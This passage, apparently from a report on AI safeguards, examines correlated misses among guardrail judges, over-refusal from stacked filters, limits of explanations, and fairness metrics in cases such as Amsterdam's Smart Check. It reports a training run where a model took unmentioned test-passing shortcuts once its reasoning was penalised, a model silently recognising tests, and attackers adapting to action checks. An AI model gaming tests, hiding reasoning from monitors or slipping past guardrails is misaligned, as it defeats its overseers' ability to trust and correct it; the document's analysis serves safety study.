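Having different people write the second program helps less than one might hope. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested programs that people had written independently to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. The paper also describes newer work by Nogueira and colleagues on programs written by twelve AI models. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less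 than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

### Two judges, or a judge and some rules

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether the same thing happens with guardrails that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. The check comes first because an agent with the right access can delete a company's database in one step. One guardrail was a set of 174 rules that look for particular patterns in the text of a proposed action. The others were AI judges, language models that read the action and give a verdict. Yang ran them on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which the guardrails should have blocked.

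| | Missed separately | Missed together if independent | Actually missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge together missed about as many dangerous actions as multiplying their separate miss rates predicts. But 29 dangerous actions got past both judges when two judges were used, nearly five times as many as predicted. Putting the two judges' results into the formula gives 0.0518 = 0.0110 + 0.0940*ρ*, so *ρ*, the correlation between their misses, is about 0.43, compared with close to zero for the rules and the judge.

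Yang converts such results into "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers, each with the stack's average miss rate, that would let through as much as the real stack does. The formula is ln *P* / ln *g*, where *P* is the joint miss rate and *g* is the geometric mean of the separate rates. The two judges equalled 1.32 layers, so the second judge added about a third of what an independent one would. Under a stricter count that treats referring an action to a human as a miss, pairs of judges equalled roughly 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with one judge equalled roughly 1.9 to 2.1.

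Using a second judge from another company made little difference. When Yang added a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, it overlapped with the American models about as much as they did with each other.

On the stricter count, the four main judges together missed 19 of the 560 actions, while the rules, which are only a list of text patterns, missed between 7 and 14 when paired with any single judge. This result depends on how referrals are treated, because one judge referred 47 of the dangerous actions to a human. If a person reviews and stops all 47, the four judges together miss only 5, which is better than three of the four pairings of rules with a judge.

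Improving one layer may not improve the whole stack either. Yang extended the rules to cover cloud computing, which cut the miss rate of the rules alone by a fifth. But when the rules were combined with any three of the judges, the extension stopped no additional actions, because the judges already stopped the ones the new rules caught.

There are good reasons not to treat the rules and a judge as independent. Yang's formal test showed no clear correlation in the data, which does not establish independence. The rules and the test cases both came from Yang's own project, which had added rules after finding gaps with some of those cases. The rules missed 52.9 per cent of a set of 87 dangerous actions in areas they were not written for. On another team's collection, where every check missed most of the dangerous actions, the pairs of rules and judge were about midway between independence and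 complete overlap.

Yang's table also covers only a fixed set of actions, with no attacker adapting to the checks. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, then look for a way past the judge. The near-independence in the table is no assurance against such an attacker.

It is also unclear why the judges' misses overlap so much. Similar training may give them similar blind spots, but some dangerous actions are hard to recognise, and even quite different judges would miss them. Yang estimates that shared difficulty accounts for between 32 and 62 per cent of the excess overlap, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts misses. The harm to a company running the judges is the same either way, but the remedy may differ. Training a judge on different data might remove a shared blind spot, while catching an action that looks innocent to any reader requires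 more information about what it will do.

### Techniques that share weaknesses

Trained refusals are also a layer, and developers have several ways of training a model to behave. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as people intend. They compared the techniques against seven conditions that might cause them to fail, to see whether they would fail under the same ones.

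Three of the techniques are fairly easy to add to the way companies already train models. In the first, people rate the model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. In the second, an AI does the rating. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that these three share almost all their weaknesses. All could fail if abilities advance too far or too suddenly, if a model learns early to feign good behaviour, or if judging an answer is not much easier than producing it. They are also vulnerable to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly in many other areas.

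The techniques with fewer of these weaknesses tend to produce less capable systems. One is Scientist AI, the proposed system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Dung and Mai expect it to lag behind ordinary models in ability for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a reason not to use it. If they are right, the techniques that reduce ability the least are also among the most likely to fail together.

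They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that is faking good behaviour. Representation engineering changes a model's internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. On their analysis, the only problem that clearly defeats both is a model learning the wrong general lesson from its training, which threatens every technique they considered except Scientist AI.

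Dung and Mai based these judgements on theory, ran no experiments, and call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their table records whether a technique is open to a kind of failure but not how likely that failure is, so nobody can calculate a *ρ* from it. The table also conflicts with their text in places. For example, the table lists iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, as free of the risk from deceptive models, but they write in the text that the technique may be prone to it. Because they set monitoring aside, their analysis doesn't show that an outside filter would fail along with the training, and it gives developers a reason to have such a filter.

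### Why false refusals add up

In most layered designs, any one filter can block a message, so both harmful and harmless messages have to get past every filter. If each of *k* filters independently blocks a share *f* of harmless messages, together they block a share of 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*, or about *kf* when *f* is small.

The bank's low-threshold filter blocked 2 per cent of harmless messages, or about 2,000 a month. Three such filters with independent errors would together block 5.9 per cent, or nearly 5,900, while three that blocked exactly the same harmless messages would still block only about 2,000. The bank wants an added filter to catch different harmful messages, but a filter that works differently may well block different harmless ones too.

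Alotaibi and Ahmed tested how often seven safeguards, separately and together, stop harmless prompts from being answered. They used Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model that is now old, and 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The model refused 8 per cent of the prompts with no safeguard. Between 8 and 39 per cent went unanswered with one safeguard at a time, and 83 per cent with all seven. Those 83 prompts included 23 that got an answer with each safeguard on its own, because some of the safeguards change how the model responds and so affect the others.

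The extra refusals added very little protection. Against an attacker who adapted to the defences, the best single safeguard let 3 per cent of attacks succeed and the full set let through about 2 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. That single safeguard left 26 per cent of the harmless prompts unanswered. Ordinary requests would go unanswered less often than these prompts, which resemble harmful ones, and newer filters make far fewer mistakes, so a commercial system could do much better. But a company that counts only the attacks it stops won't notice how many harmless requests each new layer blocks.

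A designer can avoid many refusals of harmless questions by not letting every layer block a request on its own. Anthropic's two-step system refuses a question only if it triggers both checks. A harmful exchange can therefore get through if either check misses it, so the first check has to be sensitive enough to send nearly everything harmful to the second.

### Choosing the next layer

A series of filters can miss a threat entirely if none of them has the information needed to detect it, even if they catch other threats well. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, illustrate this with an assistant that searches an insurer's documents, using assumed rather than measured catch rates. A direct attempt to override the assistant's instructions succeeds 40 per cent of the time against the model's own refusals, and 6 per cent once there are filters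 on input and output. An employee's request for a file they have no right to see gets past the model and both filters every time. Only a control on access to each document lowers that success rate, to 2 per cent.

The next safeguard should therefore usually differ from the existing ones in what it checks or how. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends layers that rely on partly separate observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component doesn't defeat them all. If the bank already has an AI judge that reads the chatbot's drafts, adding a second might halve the misses, as one did in Yang's test, and that could be worth paying for. But a program that compares each draft with the customer's actual loan terms would probably add more, because a plausible falsehood that gets past both judges won't match the database.

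Varied safeguards can therefore make up for each other's gaps, provided at least one of them can detect the harm. Together they can let through far less than the best of them does alone. But the bank can't multiply the separate miss rates and present the result as the miss rate of the whole set. Somebody has to test the layers together, on harmless messages as well as harmful ones, and against adaptive attackers if the bank expects any.

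Layers that use different technology can still fail together if they enforce the same policy. *SAGE* lists shared policy categories, along with shared training data, among the causes of such joint failures. The bank's filters, judges and rules may work quite differently, but they all enforce what the bank has decided to forbid. If the policy is at fault, as with the chatbot built to push expensive refinancing, adding another layer that enforces it won't help. The bank would need a check by someone with the authority to question the policy.

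## Whether explanations help people catch errors

A bank that doesn't fully trust its filters can have a person check its AI systems' decisions. The third premise is that people who can see the reasons for a decision will catch most of the errors that the other safeguards miss. Suppose the bank in the earlier examples also uses AI to assess loan applications, and an employee reviews every refusal before it reaches the customer.

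The reasons will help her only if three things are true. The explanation must describe what actually led the system to recommend a refusal. She must understand it well enough to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. She must be able to act on what she notices, which takes time, authority and often information that the system didn't have.

### Four kinds of explanation

Some models are simple enough for a person to read in full. Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant one point for every £1,000 of yearly income and three for every year in her current job. It subtracts ten for every payment she has missed in the past two years, and recommends a loan at 45 points or more. An applicant who earns £35,000, has worked in the same job for four years and has missed one payment gets 35 + 12 − 10 = 37 points, so the model recommends a refusal. The employee can see that the missed payment decided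 the result, because without it the applicant would have had 47 points. If the bank turns out to have lost the payment itself, the employee can correct the record. This kind of explanation has to match what the system did, because the explanation is the model. Amsterdam's algorithm for screening welfare applications was also an explainable model.

Now suppose the bank uses a model that has hundreds of inputs and is too complex for anyone to follow. It estimates a 12 per cent chance that the applicant won't repay, and the bank refuses anyone above 10 per cent. A second program then works out an explanation. One common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the things that contributed to it. For simplicity, suppose only two facts about her matter, the missed payment and a recent change of address.

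| Facts filled in | Model's average estimate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 7% |
| Missed payment only | 10% |
| Change of address only | 8% |
| Both | 12% |

The missed payment raises the estimate by 3 points if the program adds it first (from 7 to 10) and by 4 if it adds it second (from 8 to 12). Its Shapley value is the average, 3.5 points. The change of address raises the estimate by 1 point or 2, depending on the order, so its Shapley value is 1.5. With more facts, the program averages over every possible order or a sample of orders.

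These values always add up to the 5 points that separate her from the average applicant, but they don't describe how the model reached 12 per cent. They also depend on choices the program's designers made, such as which other applicants to average over. Another method can give different reasons for the same refusal. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) note in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that explanations produced after a decision often conflict in this way.

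A program can also look for a counterfactual, a change to the application that would have reversed the decision. The bank can test a counterfactual by running the model again without the missed payment, which at least confirms whether the model's decision would have changed. But many changes might have reversed the decision, and the applicant sees only those the program selects.

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Each word a model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so on a long problem the model relies partly on what it has written to reach its answer, and reading that text can be very informative. But the model also does a lot of computation between words, and the text doesn't necessarily include everything that affected the answer.

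Interpretability researchers study those internal computations directly. The computations are certainly what the system did, but they consist of long lists of numbers. Researchers need tools to make the numbers understandable, and those tools can be wrong.

### When written reasoning leaves things out

Developers can accidentally weaken the connection between a model's reasoning and its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means scoring well in training without doing the task properly, such as by writing a program that handles only the test cases.

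Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, references to shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61 per cent, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. If the 26 per cent rise is a fair measure of the increase in shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

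This was one small run that wasn't part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, references to shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy seems sensible, but a bank that buys a model has to take the developer's word that nothing similar happened in training.

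Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve, even if developers do nothing to change it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Looking inside the model

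If models write down less of what they compute, developers have more reason to inspect the computation itself. Amodei has written that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically, instead of discovering each one by trial as they do now. Interpretability research is still far from making this possible.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to mainly try to explain fully how a model works, by breaking it into components and describing how they interact. Lindsey says this has proved difficult, and that the team now focuses more on safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

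Anthropic's team now thinks it is feasible to translate a model's internal activity into text. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that the company already runs on models in use, though the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how one of these tools works. One language model describes a model's internal activity in writing, and a second tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activity is close to the original. Leaving out something important makes the rebuilt activity less accurate, so the description has to carry a good deal of information. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so people have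 to check them in other ways.

Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers supported the finding with independent methods. This evidence is useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but much less useful to the bank's employee, who has perhaps a few minutes and a short list of reasons.

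### What people do with the reasons

Even an accurate explanation may not help someone notice a mistake. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula, which in its shorter version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

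People who saw the short formula were better at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of a longer formula, even though following either formula would have made their estimates more accurate.

The most revealing apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added the same amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overvalued the apartment. People who could see the formula had the information to spot this problem, yet they corrected the price less than those who couldn't see the formula.

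The most likely reason is that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, a notice pointed out the unusual combination of rooms to some participants. The notice improved their estimates, and among those who saw it, seeing the formula made no significant difference. A bank could similarly ask the employee for her own judgement before she sees the recommendation, and flag unusual applications.

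Those experiments used members of the public and one very simple kind of model, but a broader survey also found little benefit from explanations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

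The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people alone detected fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI alone with 73 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone reached 81 per cent and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it. If they are right, an employee who couldn't assess a loan herself would probably gain little from seeing the system's reasons.

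The same researchers have since found evidence more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). The researchers treat this result as exploratory because they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

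Better overall performance also doesn't show that people catch more errors. Suppose a system is right in 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an employee follows 70 per cent of its right recommendations and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. She gets 62.5 cases right, 52.5 by following right recommendations and 10 by rejecting wrong ones. If explanations make her 10 percentage points more likely to follow any recommendation, she gets 60 + 7.5 = 67.5 cases right but catches only 7.5 of the 25 errors.

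Suppose the system is right a share *a* of the time, and explanations raise a user's chance of following it by *d* whether or not it is right. The user's accuracy changes by *d*(2*a* − 1), so it rises whenever the system is right more than half the time. But the share of all cases in which the user catches an error falls by *d*(1 − *a*).

Two controlled experiments from 2026 found a similar pattern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether students would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. GPT-4o, now an old model, supplied a prediction, either alone or with an explanation in one of three styles, from neutral to extremely persuasive. The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but they made people more likely to follow the model, whether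 it was right or wrong.

In the other experiment, Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Explanations improved people's decisions by making them follow the advice more overall, not by helping them tell right advice from wrong. Some participants also saw what the system had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the combined advice more, although agreement was no reason for extra confidence, because the experiment was set up so that the system was right 75 per cent of the time either way. Seeing the two conclusions disagree didn't change what people did. That wasn't a mistake in this experiment, but it could be one in real use, where disagreement may well mean the advice is more likely to be wrong.

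Explanations may add little even for professionals. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI and 87.7 per cent with its predictions. Also highlighting the parts of each image that most influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5 per cent, but this further rise was not statistically significant. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found that whether the AI's advice was correct affected clinicians more consistently than whether it came with an explanation.

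One exception is a study described in the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also lists that study among three that found signs of problems such as over-reliance, which were more likely when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support, which would help explain why the results vary so much.

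Explanations probably help most when they contain something the reader can check. Mishra and colleagues cite one study in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced people's reliance specifically on incorrect answers, and other work in which reliance depended on whether people could verify a claim independently. The bank's employee can look up a missed payment in March, but she can't easily check a statement that the applicant's "account activity indicates elevated risk", however fluently a language model phrases it.

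### Finding faults and appealing decisions

Developers are often better placed than the employee to use explanations, because they can spend weeks on a model and test what they find. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their odd apartments by reading their own formula and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They would have found it harder to predict where an opaque model would make mistakes. The formula helped the researchers find a mistake, even though it made participants worse at correcting it.

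*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* quotes an argument that, in medicine, thoroughly validating a model is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. That is probably right if the aim is to find out how often the model errs. But an applicant who knows that the error rate is 5 per cent still doesn't know whether the model was wrong about her, and the rate gives her nothing to dispute.

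An explanation can be valuable to the loan applicant even if it never improves the bank employee's decisions, because she knows things about her own life that neither the employee nor the model does. If the bank tells her it refused the loan because of a missed payment, she can produce a receipt showing that she paid. This is one of the better arguments for explanations, and several laws are now based on it.

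In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation entitle people to the specific main reasons why a lender refused them credit. The lender can't just say that their score was too low. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a decision about them solely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. They can usually also contest the result and have a human intervene. The EU's AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, adds a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including some that assess creditworthiness.

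These duties apply to decisions made "solely" by automated means. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A bank may therefore still have these duties when an employee approves each refusal, if that employee almost always follows the recommendation.

In February 2025 the same court considered what the explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual.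 The words "actually applied" appear to rule out a plausible story that doesn't match what the system did.

An applicant who knows the reasons for a refusal still needs the time and confidence to appeal, and somebody at the bank has to be able to change the decision. An employee who reviews 100 refusals in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, which may not be enough to look into a disputed payment. Appeals also correct only wrongful refusals, because an applicant who is wrongly granted a loan she can't afford may not discover the mistake until she misses her first payment.

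## Whether correcting bias in data makes a system fair

An appeal can correct one decision, but it does little about a pattern of decisions that disadvantages a whole group. The fourth premise is that such a pattern is a flaw that developers can measure and correct. Amsterdam acted on this premise with unusual care. The city built an algorithm called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, found that it was biased, corrected it, tried it on real applicants, and abandoned it.

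### How bias gets into a model

A model trained on past decisions can copy the prejudices of the people who made them, as the bank's model could from old correspondence. Deleting ethnicity from the data doesn't reliably prevent this, because postal codes and other details can stand in for it. Even someone's number of previous offences can reflect racial bias in policing, as Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms*. They say this can leave developers choosing between removing all the data and keeping data they know is biased.

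A model also tends to make more mistakes about groups that its data mostly leaves out. *Toward equitable digital health* gives the example of an algorithm that may work poorly for rural patients because it was trained mainly on patients at large city hospitals. Collecting more data on rural patients would help in this case.

Developers also have to choose the target, which is the quantity the model predicts. Often they can't measure what they want to predict, such as a patient's need for care, so they use a substitute they can measure. If the substitute is less accurate for one group than for another, the model can be biased even when its data covers everyone and every entry is correct.

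### Correcting the data, the training or the threshold

Developers can reweight the data before training. Suppose that in a city's old files, 40 of 100 applicants with a Western nationality needed investigating, and 60 of 100 with a non-Western one. The developers could count each Western applicant who needed investigating 1.25 times and each non-Western one 0.83 times, and swap the two weights for applicants who didn't. Both groups then have a weighted rate of 50 per cent, so the model has less reason to link nationality with risk.

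Developers can also change the training itself by adding a penalty that grows with the gap between groups. The resulting model is usually a little less accurate overall but has a smaller gap.

After training, developers can leave the model unchanged and set a different threshold for each group. Darapaneni and colleagues give an example in which the outcome the model predicts occurs in 50 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other. With a single threshold, the model wrongly flags a larger share of the first group. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its rate of wrong flags to 26.9 per cent, the same as the first group's.

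The rates are now equal only because the model wrongly flags more people in the second group, which helps nobody in the first. Raising the first group's threshold instead would spare some of its members from being wrongly flagged, but the model would miss more real cases. Either way, two people with the same score can get different results because they belong to different groups. Many people would call this unfair, and some laws may forbid it.

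### When cost stands in for health

Correcting bias in the data does little if the system is trained to predict the wrong thing. The best-known case is an algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

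The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted future costs. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, and the algorithm scored them as if they were healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

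The algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. An auditor who checked only whether it did what it was trained to do would have found nothing wrong. Adding more records of Black patients wouldn't have fixed the problem, because the algorithm would still have been predicting cost.

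Changing the target helped. The manufacturer confirmed the bias using data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers has worked, reports that this cut the bias by 86 per cent on one measure, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* puts the reduction at 84 per cent. Either figure is good evidence for the fourth premise, because researchers measured an injustice and developers removed most of it. But the researchers found the bias only by comparing the scores with something other than the algorithm's own target.

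### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Dutch officials had good reason to worry about bias. A national algorithm for detecting fraud in childcare benefits had contributed to a scandal in which the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, mostly migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, a system the city began designing in 2019 to take over the screening of welfare applications from caseworkers. A caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped Smart Check would help it investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those it did investigate,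 and treat groups more equally. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid close substitutes such as postal codes. They used an explainable boosting machine, which roughly adds up a separate contribution from each feature, much like the bank's points model. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

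Employees reviewed flagged applications before the city could refuse them. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry says that one employee would check whether the application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision. The city also trained employees not to rely too heavily on the model.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In late 2021, city staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and advocates. The developers used fewer variables and dropped age in response to the council's comments, but the council still opposed the whole project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

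The council thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The council also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control, according to openresearch.amsterdam, a website that hosts the city's research. The city could act on the complaint about age by deleting a variable. No change to the model would have answered the other two objections, and the city went ahead despite them.

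In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first version and found serious bias. That version was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch nationality than those with it, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The analysts then ran the same test on the caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

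### Several measures of one model

Whether the first version was unfair, and to whom, depends on how fairness is measured. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained detailed results from the city. The last two rows below are calculated from the others.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
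| False positive rate: wrong flags as a share of applicants who didn't need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate: wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Base rate: share of applicants who did need investigating | about 47% | about 60% |
| True positive rate: share of those applicants whom the model flagged | about 44% | about 59% |

Of every 100 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 34.58, including 13.70 wrongly. Those 13.70 were 25.86 per cent of the applicants who didn't need investigating, so about 53 didn't need it and 47 did, which makes the Dutch base rate about 47 per cent. The model was right about the other 20.88 it flagged, or about 44 per cent of the 47 who needed investigating.

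The model looks harsher on non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows. By the false discovery rate, it looks harsher on Dutch applicants, because a flag against one of them was more likely to be a mistake. Someone who cares most about innocent people would look at the false positive rate, while an investigator who wants a flag to mean the same thing for everyone would look at the false discovery rate.

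Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is reasonable for a welfare office, but other decisions call for other measures. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest that equal false positive rates matter most when a court decides whether to detain someone, because each false positive means detaining a person who would not have offended. For a medical screening test that only leads to further checks, missing the same share of sick people in each group may matter more.

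A common test in American employment law compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that a group's selection rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's rate. The bank in the earlier example, which granted postponements to 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another, would fail this test, because 45 is 75 per cent of 60.

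Even the false positive rate can mislead. Suppose a model wrongly flags 26 of the 100 people in a group who don't need investigating. If another 100 people join the group who have very simple finances and don't need investigating either, and the model flags none of them, the rate falls from 26 to 13 per cent, although nothing has improved for the first 100. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

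### What the mathematics rules out

A developer might hope to avoid the choice by making all the rates equal. This is usually impossible. Let *p* be a group's base rate, and write FPR, TPR and FDR for the false positive, true positive and false discovery rates. The wrongly flagged share of the group is FPR × (1 − *p*), and the rightly flagged share is TPR × *p*. The first divided by the second is FDR/(1 − FDR), the ratio of wrong flags to right ones. It follows that

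FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR.

Smart Check's figures fit, since 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259 for Dutch applicants and 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 0.439 for non-Dutch applicants.

Now suppose two groups have different base rates, and the model catches some real cases but also flags some people wrongly. If the groups have the same FDR and the same TPR, the equation gives them different FPRs. The three rates therefore can't all be equal unless the base rates are equal or the model makes no false positives, as a perfect predictor would. (A model that caught nobody could also equalise them, but it would be useless.)

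Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equivalent equation while examining a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had called the tool biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White ones. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended, so a tool whose ratings were equally reliable for both groups had to make some kind of error more often for one group than for the other.

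*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. The first condition is that a given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in each group. The other two are that the average score is the same across groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to human judges and caseworkers as well.

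A correction can reduce bias by several definitions at once without contradicting the theorem. Some corrections do reduce it by one definition and increase it by another, but Lighthouse Reports overstates the theorem when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole in which this always happens. Suppose Amsterdam had improved the model for Dutch applicants until their true positive and false discovery rates matched those of non-Dutch applicants, at 59 and 33 per cent. By the equation, the Dutch false positive rate would have been 26.3 per cent. The other three gaps in the table would also have shrunk, with the gap in the share flagged falling from 18 percentage points to 11.

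The improved model couldn't close every gap. Among applicants who didn't need investigating, non-Dutch applicants would still have been 1.67 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be flagged. That ratio comes entirely from the base rates (1.482 divided by 0.888).

Developers may also accept rates that are nearly equal. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) shows that many models can come close to equality on three fairness measures at once, even when base rates differ moderately. Experiments on five real datasets supported this. The paper also shows that near-equality can be easier to reach when an organisation can act on only a few cases. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) reports a way of adjusting a model's outputs that improved several fairness measures at once with little loss of performance.

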